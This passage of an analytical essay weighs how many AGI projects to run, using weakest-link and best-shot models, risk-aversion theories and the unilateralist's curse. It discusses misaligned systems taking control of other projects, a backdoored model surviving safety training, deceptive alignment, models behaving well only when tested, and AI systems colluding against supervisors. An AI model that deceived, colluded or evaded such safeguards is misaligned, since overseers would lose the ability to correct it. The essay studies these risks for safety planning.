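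But Price's suggestions do not clearly favor splitting. One is that nobody should knowingly let their descendants fall below some minimum merely for the modest benefit of others. Another allows a lottery in which most descendants make small sacrifices so that one is certain to win the jackpot. When exactly one strategy works, splitting guarantees a winner, but the losers go extinct, which is not a small sacrifice. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) finds a related gap in Wallace's argument, which does not justify ignoring other branches when forming preferences in one of them. Preferring a guaranteed surviving fraction may therefore be rational, but the physics does not require it.

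The case for a guarantee is weaker if distant civilizations exist. Suppose the value of the universe grows with the square root of the number of surviving civilizations, and Earth's is the only one. Splitting then has a 41% higher expected value than choosing one strategy. If 100 others of the same size survive whatever happens on Earth, the expected gain from splitting is only about 0.1% larger than from choosing one. The square-root curve is nearly straight over such a small change, so half of Earth's future adds almost exactly half as much value as all of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this point about any view that puts an upper limit on the value of the whole universe. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that a large enough population elsewhere has a similar effect on many other views that do not simply add up value.

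The reply that only humanity's contribution matters, however much life exists elsewhere, makes it harder to explain why someone should be satisfied that a different branch survives. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises this puzzle about individuals. If it were enough that identical copies live on elsewhere, people should hardly mind dying here, but most people do.

### What a guarantee costs

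In the examples above, a guarantee doesn't worsen the average outcome only because the two strategies are equally good. In the earlier example of two settlements, moving one from the strategy with a 20% risk to the independent one with a 30% risk raised the average risk from 20% to 25% and cut the chance of losing both from 20% to 6%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on *h*, the value of saving one settlement as a share of the value of saving both. Using the better strategy in both settlements has an expected value of 0.8. With independent strategies, there is a 56% chance that both settlements survive and a 38% chance that exactly one does, for an expected value of 0.56 + 0.38*h*. This is more than 0.8 only if *h* is above about 0.63. The trade is therefore worthwhile if value grows with the square root of the surviving fraction, which makes *h* 0.71, but not if value grows in proportion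 to the fraction, which makes *h* 0.5.

The guarantee adds less average risk if a small surviving share is enough. A quantum measurement could give the better strategy 99% of the total weight and the worse one 1%. The average risk would then rise only from 20% to 20.1%, while the chance that nothing survives would still fall to 6%. The 6% figure again depends on each strategy's success being a fixed fact and the two being independent. But someone would care much about this only if they valued saving 1% of the future almost as highly as saving all of it.

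With one Earth and one history, an even coin toss between the same strategies raises humanity's risk from 20% to 25%, and there is no other branch where the benefit could occur. Running both strategies at once is different because the result depends on whether one project's failure can spread to the other.

### Bostrom's rule

When there is only one future, Bostrom's maxipok rule favors whichever strategy, or combination of strategies, is most likely to avoid existential catastrophe. Maximin cannot rank the strategies if every one of them could end in extinction, because they all have the same worst case.

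Maxipok is less clear when there are several branches, because an acceptable outcome could mean that a given branch survives or that at least one does. The first reading favors using the 20% strategy in every branch, while the second favors splitting. Bostrom's argument from expected losses supports the first reading, because if value adds up across lives, losing half of all future lives is half as bad as losing all of them.

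Maxipok can also go wrong when acceptable outcomes differ in value. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but permanently lower the value of civilization by 5%, by locking in authoritarian control and leaving less room for political diversity. If the best future is worth 1, the world government has an expected value of 0.95 and the status quo 0.99. Under maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

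Maxipok works well if nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless, because expected value then depends almost entirely on the probability of avoiding catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi reject that assumption, arguing that early decisions that don't threaten survival, such as which values developers build into transformative AI, can also change the future permanently. Bostrom presented maxipok as a rule of thumb, but according to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he had told risk-neutral utilitarians in an earlier essay to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

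The objection implies that the AI strategy with the lowest risk of catastrophe is not always the best one. A worldwide project under one authority might be a little safer than several national ones but still be a worse choice if it permanently limited what people could do afterwards. Maxipok is a good guide when strategies differ a lot in risk and only slightly in the quality of the futures they leave open.

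### Risk aversion about humanity's survival

Neither maxipok nor the average necessarily captures how cautious people should be. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *R* of the probability of getting at least that much. If *R*(*x*) = *x*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *R*(*x*) = *x*², an improvement with a 50% chance counts for only a quarter of its value, so the person is risk-averse.

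*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it* (Pettigrew 2022) illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. At the first, she is certain to see 49 new species. At the second, she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher average, 50, but it seems reasonable to prefer the first even if each new species gives the same pleasure. Someone with *R*(*x*) = *x*² would value the second reserve at only 25 species.

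This kind of caution does not favor variety when there is one future and all that matters is whether civilization survives. If survival has a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0, a strategy with a 20% risk of catastrophe scores *R*(0.8), and one with a 30% risk scores *R*(0.7). Greater caution lowers both scores, but *R* always rises with probability, so the lower-risk strategy scores higher however cautious the person is.

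The result can differ when there are two settlements, because it is then possible to save only one. If exactly one of two strategies works, splitting guarantees half the total value, while choosing one strategy scores only *R*(0.5), or 0.25 if *R*(*x*) = *x*². A cautious person would split even if value were proportional to the surviving fraction. But caution has to be fairly strong to justify also using a worse strategy. In the example with risks of 20% and 30%, the split scores 0.60 and the better strategy 0.64 under the same *R*. With *x*⁴, the split would score higher, at 0.44 against 0.41.

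Buchak has also applied the theory to charity. A cautious donor choosing between two equally promising charities should divide the money unless the charities succeed and fail together. But if everyone else already supports the first charity, the donor may do better to give everything to the second, because what matters is how the world's total giving is spread. This could be a reason to fund a neglected AI safety method, as long as the benefits of different methods add up. The reason is weaker if the methods only change the probability of one all-or-nothing outcome.

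Pettigrew shows that the same caution can have a disturbing result once some futures are worse than extinction. In his example, a long and happy future has a probability of one in 100,000, and a long and miserable one has a probability of one in ten million. The two are equally far from zero in value, so the happy future dominates the ordinary average. With *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, the happy future's weight shrinks to about one in 32 million, while the miserable one's grows to about one in seven million. On these numbers, a person slightly more cautious than this would rather donate to a charity that hastens a painless extinction than to one that prevents extinction.

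The recommendation depends on how likely and how bad the miserable future is, and on the assumption that preventing extinction makes both long futures proportionally more likely. Pettigrew is undecided whether to accept the recommendation or reject one of the premises. But the example shows a weakness in guaranteeing that "something survives". Two independent strategies make it more likely that at least one settlement survives, but they can also make it more likely that at least one ends up in lasting misery. Someone especially worried about the worst futures may therefore prefer one well-understood strategy to several unfamiliar ones.

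Pettigrew thinks choices that could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. In Pettigrew's example, a mountaineer is leading a group of eight who are roped together. Five want to go on to the summit and three would rather turn back, although they all agree about the odds and about how bad an injury would be. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. If that is right, people making decisions about AI should perhaps be more cautious than they would be when deciding only for themselves.

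In *Should we give to more than one charity*, Snowden (2019) argues instead that people choosing for others should reject risk aversion and maximize expected welfare. Other philosophers doubt that anyone can defer to the attitudes of future people in this case, partly because the decision also affects which people will exist. These disagreements are unresolved, but as long as there is one future and nothing in it is worse than extinction, cautious and risk-neutral people should still both rank AI strategies by their probability of survival.

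### Wanting to make a difference

People often spread their efforts because they want to be confident that they personally achieved something. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor with $1,000 and two health charities, each of which has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Giving everything to one leaves a 50% chance of having achieved nothing, while dividing the money might lower this to 25%. Dividing it is attractive to someone who is averse to risk in the difference they make, but that preference does not follow from being averse to risk in how well the world goes.

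These two kinds of caution can conflict. Suppose a coin toss will leave the world with a value of 10 on heads or 0 on tails if a donor does nothing. Option A adds 10 either way, for a total of 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, for a total of 10 or 21. B is better for the world because it replaces an even chance of 20 with an even chance of 21 and is otherwise the same. But a donor who badly wants to make a difference will choose A, which is certain to add 10. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such a preference cannot come purely from concern for others.

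To repair the preference, *Better difference-making views* suggests, among other changes, ignoring which side of the coin goes with which outcome. The donor would compare the worst result of each option with the worst result of doing nothing, and the best with the best. Option A then adds 10 in both comparisons, and option B adds 10 in one and 11 in the other, so the donor chooses B.

Risk aversion about the difference one personally makes is also a poor guide to decisions about extinction. Greaves told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that someone who wants to be sure of making a difference should not work on preventing extinction, because one person's work has only a minuscule chance of determining whether it happens. Yet someone who is risk-averse about the fate of the world might have a strong reason to do that work.

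The same motive can even discourage useful variety. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, two people each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, equal to, say, a tenth of a life. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. If both people choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives. If each insists on personally making a difference, they both choose the safe one and achieve the equivalent of only 3.8. AI safety researchers could make the same mistake by all working on one modest, dependable method when they could have split up between two riskier ones, one of which would succeed if the other failed.

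## When one failure is enough, and when one success is enough

The two settlements in the earlier example could neither harm nor help each other, but AI projects on the same planet can do both. In a weakest-link case, one project's failure is enough to ruin everyone. This could happen if a dangerous system escaped from one lab and nobody could stop it. In a best-shot case, one project's success is enough to protect everyone, for example if the other labs adopt its safety method.

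The names come from economics. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, which benefit everyone no matter who pays for them. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available to a community is the sum of its members' contributions, but Hirshleifer considered other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts. If farmers each maintain a stretch of a dike, the lowest stretch determines whether their land floods. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a vaccine that everyone can use once one team finds it.

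Whether one failure or one success is enough affects how hard people try. A farmer cannot rely on the neighbors to make up for a low stretch of dike, but a vaccine team can hope that another team will succeed. Hirshleifer showed that communities undersupply weakest-link goods less than goods that depend on everyone's total contribution, and undersupply best-shot goods more. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments. If the pattern holds for AI, labs will tend to neglect safety research that any one of them could do for all, and take more care where any lab's failure would ruin them all. But a lab gains little by being careful if it expects a careless rival to cause a disaster anyway.

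*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2021) applies this distinction to AI, separating outcomes that depend on a single actor from those that depend on a combination of actors. A simple model shows how much the distinction matters.

### Five projects with a 20% risk each

Suppose there are *n* projects, each with probability *p* of failing. With probability *r* they all share the same outcome, and otherwise their outcomes are independent. The chance that any two projects both fail is then *rp* + (1 − *r*)*p*², so *r* is the correlation between their failures.

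In the weakest-link case, humanity survives only if no project fails. If the projects share one fate, the chance of this is 1 − *p*, and if their fates are independent, it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The overall chance of survival is therefore

*r*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In the best-shot case, humanity survives unless every project fails, so the chance of survival is

*r*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*ⁿ).

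Alternatively, the first project to finish may decide the outcome, because its system can quickly take control of the others or shut them down. The chance of survival is then 1 − *p*, whatever happens to the other projects. The table gives the results for five projects, each with a 20% risk of failing.

| Correlation of failures | One failure ruins everyone | One success protects everyone | First to finish decides |
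|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 99.97% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 90% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Lower correlation hurts in the weakest-link case, helps in the best-shot case and makes no difference if the first project decides everything. With the same risk per project, five independent projects could leave humanity with a one-in-three chance of survival in the weakest-link case and make survival almost certain in the best-shot case.

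The 80% in the last column assumes that speed and safety are unrelated. If careless projects tend to finish first, the chance of survival is lower. The model also holds each project's risk fixed as the number of projects grows, though competition could raise that risk.

The results change only a little if correlation arises in some way other than a fully shared fate. Suppose a shared flaw makes all five projects fail together 10% of the time, and independent failures bring each project's total risk to 20%. The correlation is then about 0.44, and the chance of survival is 50% in the weakest-link case and 90% in the best-shot case. The formulas above give 54% and 91% for the same correlation.

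### How likely the best-shot case has to be

Nobody knows in advance which case applies. Let *w* be the probability of the best-shot case and 1 − *w* the probability of the weakest-link case. With *n* independent projects, the chance of survival is *w*(1 − *p*ⁿ) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a single project, it is 1 − *p*.

Two projects are better than one only if *w* is more than 50%, whatever the risk at each project. A second project matters only if one of the two fails and the other succeeds. It can save everyone in the best-shot case if it succeeds and the original fails, but it ruins everyone in the weakest-link case if it fails and the original succeeds. These two combinations of success and failure are equally likely, so the decision depends only on which case is more probable.

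Five projects need a higher *w*, more than about 70% when each has a 20% risk of failure. The second project already removes most of the risk that they all fail, so the other three add little protection, but each adds another chance of a failure that ruins everyone.

| Probability of the best-shot case | 1 project | 2 projects | 3 projects | 5 projects | 10 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 75% | 66% | 55% |
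| 60% | 80% | 83% | 80% | 73% | 64% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 87% | 82% |
| 90% | 80% | 93% | 94% | 93% | 91% |

With these numbers, even someone who is 90% confident that the best-shot case applies should prefer three independent projects to ten, so the argument for "several" projects mostly supports running a few.

Correlation changes the size of the gain or loss but not the break-even point. Five perfectly correlated projects do exactly as well as one, so a higher correlation only moves the chance of survival toward 80%. For example, if *w* is 50%, five independent projects give a 66% chance of survival, and five with a correlation of 0.5 give 73%. The possibility that the first project decides everything has the same effect. Five projects are still worthwhile only if the best-shot case is at least 2.4 times as likely as the weakest-link case.

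The break-even point for five projects depends on how risky each one is. It is 78% if each project has a 5% risk, 50% if each has a 50% risk and 30% if each has an 80% risk. A single project with an 80% risk will probably ruin everyone anyway, so there is less to lose by adding others. Pessimism about every project can therefore be a reason to run more of them, but only if one success could protect everyone.

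Many situations fall between these extremes. Cornes (2007) extended Hirshleifer's analysis to "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, for which the lowest or highest contribution matters most but doesn't alone determine the outcome. For AI, the safe projects might be able to contain one failure but not four. With five independent projects and a 20% risk at each, the chance of survival is 33% if the safe projects can contain no failures, 74% if they can contain one and 94% if they can contain two. A single project has an 80% chance, so five are safer than one only if three safe projects could contain two dangerous ones.

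### More draws from the urn

The worry about adding projects resembles an argument Bostrom made about inventions in general. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot undo an invention once it is made.

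Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly ban all three, and among millions of people a few would use the method. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. But physicists did not know this until they investigated.

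This argument came up in December 2024 in a discussion of Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's post for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The post is about whether Western companies and governments should merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Aaron Scher objected in a comment that the post left out an important reason for merging.

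Scher argued that each AGI project is like a separate draw from an urn of possible AI systems. Some of these systems are aligned, meaning they have the goals their developers intended, and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws and a greater chance that at least one system is misaligned. If each draw has a 5% risk of misalignment, the risk of at least one misaligned system is 14% with three independent draws and 23% with five. The risk grows with the number of projects even if they do not race, though Scher thought racing would make it worse by increasing both the number of draws and the share of misaligned systems in the urn.

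A ball in Bostrom's urn, unlike one in Scher's, is a technology, which has the same color whoever draws it. If AGI were a black ball of this kind, all the projects would face the same danger, and reducing their number might delay the catastrophe without preventing it. Scher's argument requires the projects' fates to be at least partly independent, and Scher described them as "somewhat independent".

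Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that a misaligned system would be more dangerous alone than in a world with powerful aligned systems. Scher had assumed that one bad apple spoils the bunch, but Davidson wrote that it was also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible lab could share an alignment method that works on very capable systems, publish convincing experiments showing that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, or show that careful development can be profitable.

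Davidson compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it. The average number of solutions per project is the same, but Davidson preferred the five because the two successful projects could help the rest. The five are certain to include both a success and a failure, so they are clearly the better choice in the best-shot case, where one success is enough, and clearly the worse choice in the weakest-link case, where one failure is enough to cause disaster.

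In a later exchange, Davidson still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. Davidson was more worried about racing by then, but the model gives the same ranking even without racing. If *w* is 60% and each project has a 20% risk, the chance of survival is 80% with one project, 83% with two and 70% with six.

### Attack and defense

Whether one failure is enough depends largely on whether attacking humanity is easier than defending it. Scher's central claim was that if one side tried to destroy humanity and another with similar resources tried to protect it, the destroyers would win. People die easily, and an attacker could gain control by threatening a few of them and their families. Scher also noted that terrorists often succeed, that about 8% of American presidents were assassinated in office, and that engineered pathogens and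 autonomous weapons seem to favor the attacker.

Some of this evidence is weak. The assassinations show that it is hard to protect one well-known person, but killing or controlling everyone is a much bigger task. Scher agreed that killing all of humanity with current technology would be quite hard. The defenders could also have far more computing power, money and people than the attacker if four of five projects had aligned systems and governments and armies helped them.

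More resources may not help against a weapon that spreads by itself. Bostrom compares two technologies that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to use. One produces a single bulky nuclear bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. This would make terrorism much worse, but most cities would probably survive. The other produces a biological agent that can kill billions after one release. One success by one group would be enough, so civilization would probably not last more than a few years without much stronger policing or global governance. AI projects are more likely to be in a weakest-link situation if their systems can design or release something like this agent.

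Scher later generalized the argument about defense. Superintelligent AI might produce a hundred years of technological progress in about five years, including many lethal technologies. Aligned AI systems would have to prepare a defense against every one of them in time. If there were ten such technologies and each defense had a 95% chance of working, the chance that all ten worked would be only about 60%.

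That calculation treats the defenses as independent. A defense aimed at the attacker could work against all ten weapons at once, for example by finding the misaligned system and shutting off its computers. In that case, humanity's chance of survival could be close to 95%. Scher accepted that some defenses of this kind would work, such as controlling who uses advanced computing or banning advanced AI by treaty, but regarded most of them as forms of centralization.

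This part of the disagreement is partly about what "centralized" means. Davidson used it to mean that only one project pre-trains models, so strict rules for five separate labs would not count. A common rule that could keep any lab from training or releasing a dangerous system would reduce the danger from the least safe lab while leaving several projects in place. But authorities might not be able to enforce the rule, and a single lab that evaded it might defeat its purpose.

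The balance between attack and defense can also change over time. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening when someone discovers a dangerous technology and closing when protection becomes affordable. If no protection is possible, the vulnerability is permanent. Davidson thought that one good project would probably be enough with the AI of late 2024 and the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. On that view, the best number of projects falls as AI improves. A world that starts with several would then need to stop or merge some before their systems become too dangerous, which could be hard if each has become rich and politically powerful.

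Poor security can also make a project a weak link. If someone steals a powerful model from one lab, it may not matter how well the other labs protect theirs. In Scher's example, hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into one central project. If there are three projects instead, the hackers must divide their effort and have a 33% chance against each, which gives them a 70% chance of stealing at least one model. Hadshar answered that the US government could probably provide strong security to between two and five projects. A single, very important project might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks.

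### Would a safe method reach the other projects in time?

One lab's safe method protects everyone only if people recognize that it works, the lab shares it, and the other labs adopt it before one of them causes a catastrophe. If each step has an 80% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all three is only 51%. If the alternative is the weakest-link case, this is barely enough to justify two projects and well short of the 70% needed for five.

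Scher estimated the chance that each of Davidson's suggestions would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe. The estimate was 75% if a lab shared an alignment method that worked on very capable systems, 30% for convincing experiments about power-seeking, and 20% for good examples of responsible development. So Scher and Davidson disagreed more about whether a lab would share such a method than about whether sharing it would help.

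Scher doubted that companies would hand valuable trade secrets to competitors. Labs had published safety research, but mostly not the parts they used in their own products. Davidson thought sharing would fit many companies' missions, although they might still refuse. Davidson also thought a lab could help without giving away its method. It could use its aligned system to test other labs' models, or to prove that its own system was safe, which might win it customers.

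Scher expected few customers to respond, since perhaps fewer than 500 people could check such a proof. Davidson replied that people often defer to a few experts, such as a regulator or a government AI institute, and that customers have a selfish reason to avoid an AI system that might act against them. Both later became more pessimistic, after several companies released models that plainly lied and customers used them anyway because they were so capable. A misaligned system might also behave well in everyday use, giving customers no reason to switch.

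According to *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), advances in interpretability or robustness usually end up influencing the whole field, though a company can use intellectual property law to restrict a new method for a while. The paper adds that sharing may be slow or incomplete. Some safety methods make AI more capable, or require very capable AI to work, so a government may treat them as military or commercial assets. A lab that receives a method may also lack the computing power, money or specialists to use it.

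A single success may not prevent failures elsewhere soon enough. Scher thought that getting an aligned system three months before someone else gets a misaligned one would help only a little. The best open-weight model trails the leading proprietary ones by about three months, and people who download it can ignore every safety method that the labs share.

A longer lead helps only if the leader knows how to use it. Gwern, in *winning arms races*, asks what the United States would do if it built AGI a year before China. It could hack Chinese AI programs, seek a worldwide ban and enforce it with air strikes, license its system to China, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Gwern suspects that governments would choose an easy stopgap. If so, the first project to succeed would not decide everything or protect everyone. The United States faced a similar question after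 1945, and as Bostrom notes, the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb four years later.

Even a method that works and spreads may protect people only for a while. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the first AGI might be safe enough while later, more powerful systems are not. It also argues that people could misuse aligned systems, or that those systems could gradually take over. Projects may therefore need to succeed again with each new generation of models, whereas one catastrophe would be permanent.

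### Warnings from contained failures

The analysis so far assumes that each project's fate is fixed in advance. In reality, people can change their plans when another project gets into trouble. A failure small enough to contain can warn everyone else before they make the same mistake.

Blomquist and colleagues describe how the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to safety improvements in the United States and eventually contributed to international standards. One plant's failure made others safer because the damage was limited and people could investigate what had gone wrong.

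Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, they calculated that a new bomb would yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the physicists made their mistake in the later calculation, because nobody could have learned from a mistake in the earlier one.

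*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* is fairly optimistic that, if future systems are largely scaled-up versions of current ones, people can develop and test safety methods on today's models and apply what they learn to stronger ones. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that trial and error may stop working once systems are more powerful than people, because losing control of them would be irreversible. It recommends watching for earlier warning signs, such as whether methods that reduce deception keep working as models grow. A single project that saw from these signs that it was on the wrong track might be able to halt in time.

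The more alike two projects are, the more useful one's failure is as a warning about the other. In the model above, if one project fails, the chance that another also fails is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 20%, that chance is 20% if the projects are independent, 60% if the correlation is 0.5, and 100% if it is 1. A lab should be very worried if a project using nearly the same method has just failed, but it learns little about its own system from the failure of an unrelated method.

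For example, suppose two projects in a weakest-link case finish a year apart, each has a 20% risk of failing, and half of all failures are containable. With a correlation of 0.5, humanity has an 83% chance of surviving if the second project continues after a contained failure of the first, and an 86% chance if it stops. If the projects are independent, stopping raises the chance only from 81% to 82%. A single project would give humanity a 90% chance, better than either pair, because only one project could cause an uncontained failure.

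Instead of stopping, the later lab could fix the flaw or switch to a method that does not share it. The warning is most useful when it comes from a lab that used the same method and another method is available to switch to. This is another reason to keep alternatives ready, as in the earlier example of testing before committing.

For one project's failure to warn the others, they must also learn of it in time to react. Projects that finish within weeks of each other may not have that time, and a company may hide an embarrassing failure from regulators and competitors. A single project would know about its own failures, though its managers might be reluctant to halt the only project. If there are several projects, requiring labs to report serious incidents would give them some of the same advantage.

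### Mistakes of judgment

More projects can also be dangerous because the people who run them disagree about what is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus or spraying particles into the air to cool the climate. Each member estimates the value of the step and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step is therefore taken if even one member is optimistic enough to judge it beneficial.

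In the model, each estimate equals the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the step is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero. One person deciding alone takes it by mistake about 16% of the time. With four people who judge independently, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

The arithmetic is the same as in the weakest-link case, because the chance that at least one of *N* people errs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. But Scher also pointed out that the cause is different. In the urn argument, a lab may judge its risk perfectly, accept a 5% chance of failure and be unlucky, whereas in the unilateralist's curse the step is a bad idea from the start and someone misjudges it. For example, if five labs each have to decide whether to release a new type of model that is in fact unsafe, the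 most optimistic lab will release it first.

Errors of judgment and bad luck also have different remedies. Labs can reduce errors of judgment without merging by pooling their opinions. In the example above, requiring a majority of the five labs to agree before any model is released would cut the chance of a harmful release from 58% to about 3%. Voting doesn't reduce the risk from bad luck, since five labs that correctly agree to take a 5% risk still take it five times.

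Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Members of the group can discuss their evidence, or leave the decision to the group or to someone it trusts. Someone who cannot consult the others can estimate the action's value as if everyone else had decided against it, which usually means being more cautious. In one version of their model, when two people can act, each should do so only if they estimate the value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. When four people can act, the threshold is 1 standard deviation.

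The same problem can also prevent useful steps. If an action requires everyone's consent, one person who is too pessimistic can block it, much as one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. If a pause in AI development works only when every leading lab joins, one lab that underestimates the danger can make it fail. Requiring unanimity before labs pause therefore makes the curse worse when the danger is real, unlike requiring it before they release a model.

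*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that people who act without general approval have often done good, and notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to applying the principle everywhere, but a weaker one to applying it to steps that could cause an existential catastrophe, because history cannot contain an example of one. Labs could therefore decide collectively only on steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a very dangerous model, and leave one another free to pursue unpopular research.

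## Shared causes of failure in safety methods and AI models

The calculations above assumed a figure for the correlation between failures. Researchers have studied this correlation by working out which conditions would defeat each safety method and by counting how often separately built systems make the same mistakes.

### One common cause among ten safeguards

In the earlier example, ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases. Suppose instead that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that disables all ten at once, such as a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. The common cause occurs in 1% of cases, so all ten safeguards fail together about 1% of the time, as often as two independent safeguards would.

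| Share of failures due to the common cause | 2 safeguards all fail | 3 safeguards all fail | 10 safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

When the common cause accounts for a tenth of failures, going from three safeguards to ten lowers the risk that all of them fail by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An unreliable safeguard can then be more useful than a reliable one. Adding an eleventh safeguard that fails 30% of the time but is immune to the common cause cuts the joint failure rate from 1% to 0.3%, while adding one that fails only when the common cause occurs leaves it at 1%. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favor methods that fail for unusual reasons, even if those methods fail more often.

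In a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, one flaw survived several safeguards. The model had a backdoor, which made it misbehave only when its instructions contained a certain trigger. RLHF did not reliably remove the backdoor, and neither did training on helpful, harmless and honest answers or training on inputs meant to provoke bad behavior. All three methods correct behavior that developers can observe, and the model showed no bad behavior to correct when the trigger was absent.

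### Seven safety methods and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven alignment methods. The methods include RLHF, debate, Scientist AI and AI feedback, in which a second model rates answers according to written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will end up better than its flawed instruction. Representation engineering, an interpretability method, finds patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system to reproduce the combined result.

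The first of the seven conditions is economic. A safe method may carry a "safety tax", meaning extra cost or lost performance, that developers are unwilling to pay. The others are about the AI systems themselves:

- Their capabilities might become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model might learn early in training to fake good behavior until people can no longer correct it, which researchers call deceptive alignment.
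- Several systems might collude against their supervisors.
- Training on one narrow bad habit might cause much wider misbehavior, known as emergent misalignment. This has happened to models that researchers trained to write insecure code.
- Judging an answer might be about as hard as producing it, which would make feedback unreliable.
- A model might generalize badly from its safety training, for example by behaving well only in situations that resemble it.

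The table shows whether each condition could make each method fail. "Mixed" means that Dung and Mai's own table conflicts with their discussion of the method.

| Method | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Deceptive alignment | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
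| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Mixed | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Mixed | Mixed | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are easy to add to today's models, but the same five conditions could defeat all three. All three methods adjust a pre-trained model according to a person's or an AI's judgment of its answers. A lab that combined them would have very little more protection against failures such as deceptive alignment than a lab that used only one.

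Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate could expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering does not depend on a human judge and is less vulnerable to collusion. Only bad generalization could defeat both. Dung and Mai write in their closing discussion as if representation engineering avoided this problem too, but earlier they called bad generalization a key weakness of the method because it might train a model to deceive more effectively. They also know of no highly capable general system that developers have trained with debate.

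Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from the usual methods, and both would greatly reduce performance. Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification needs a person to break up every task, which is expensive and may limit how capable the system can become. A private lab that adopted either method could fall behind its rivals, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to try them.

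Iterated amplification may also be less safe than Dung and Mai's table suggests. The table lists only two conditions that could defeat it, but in the text they add two more, deception and collusion, to which systems working on different parts of a task may be prone. For Scientist AI, they mark capability jumps as unclear in the table but count them as a failure mode in the text, partly because even a chatbot without goals could manipulate people if it were superintelligent.

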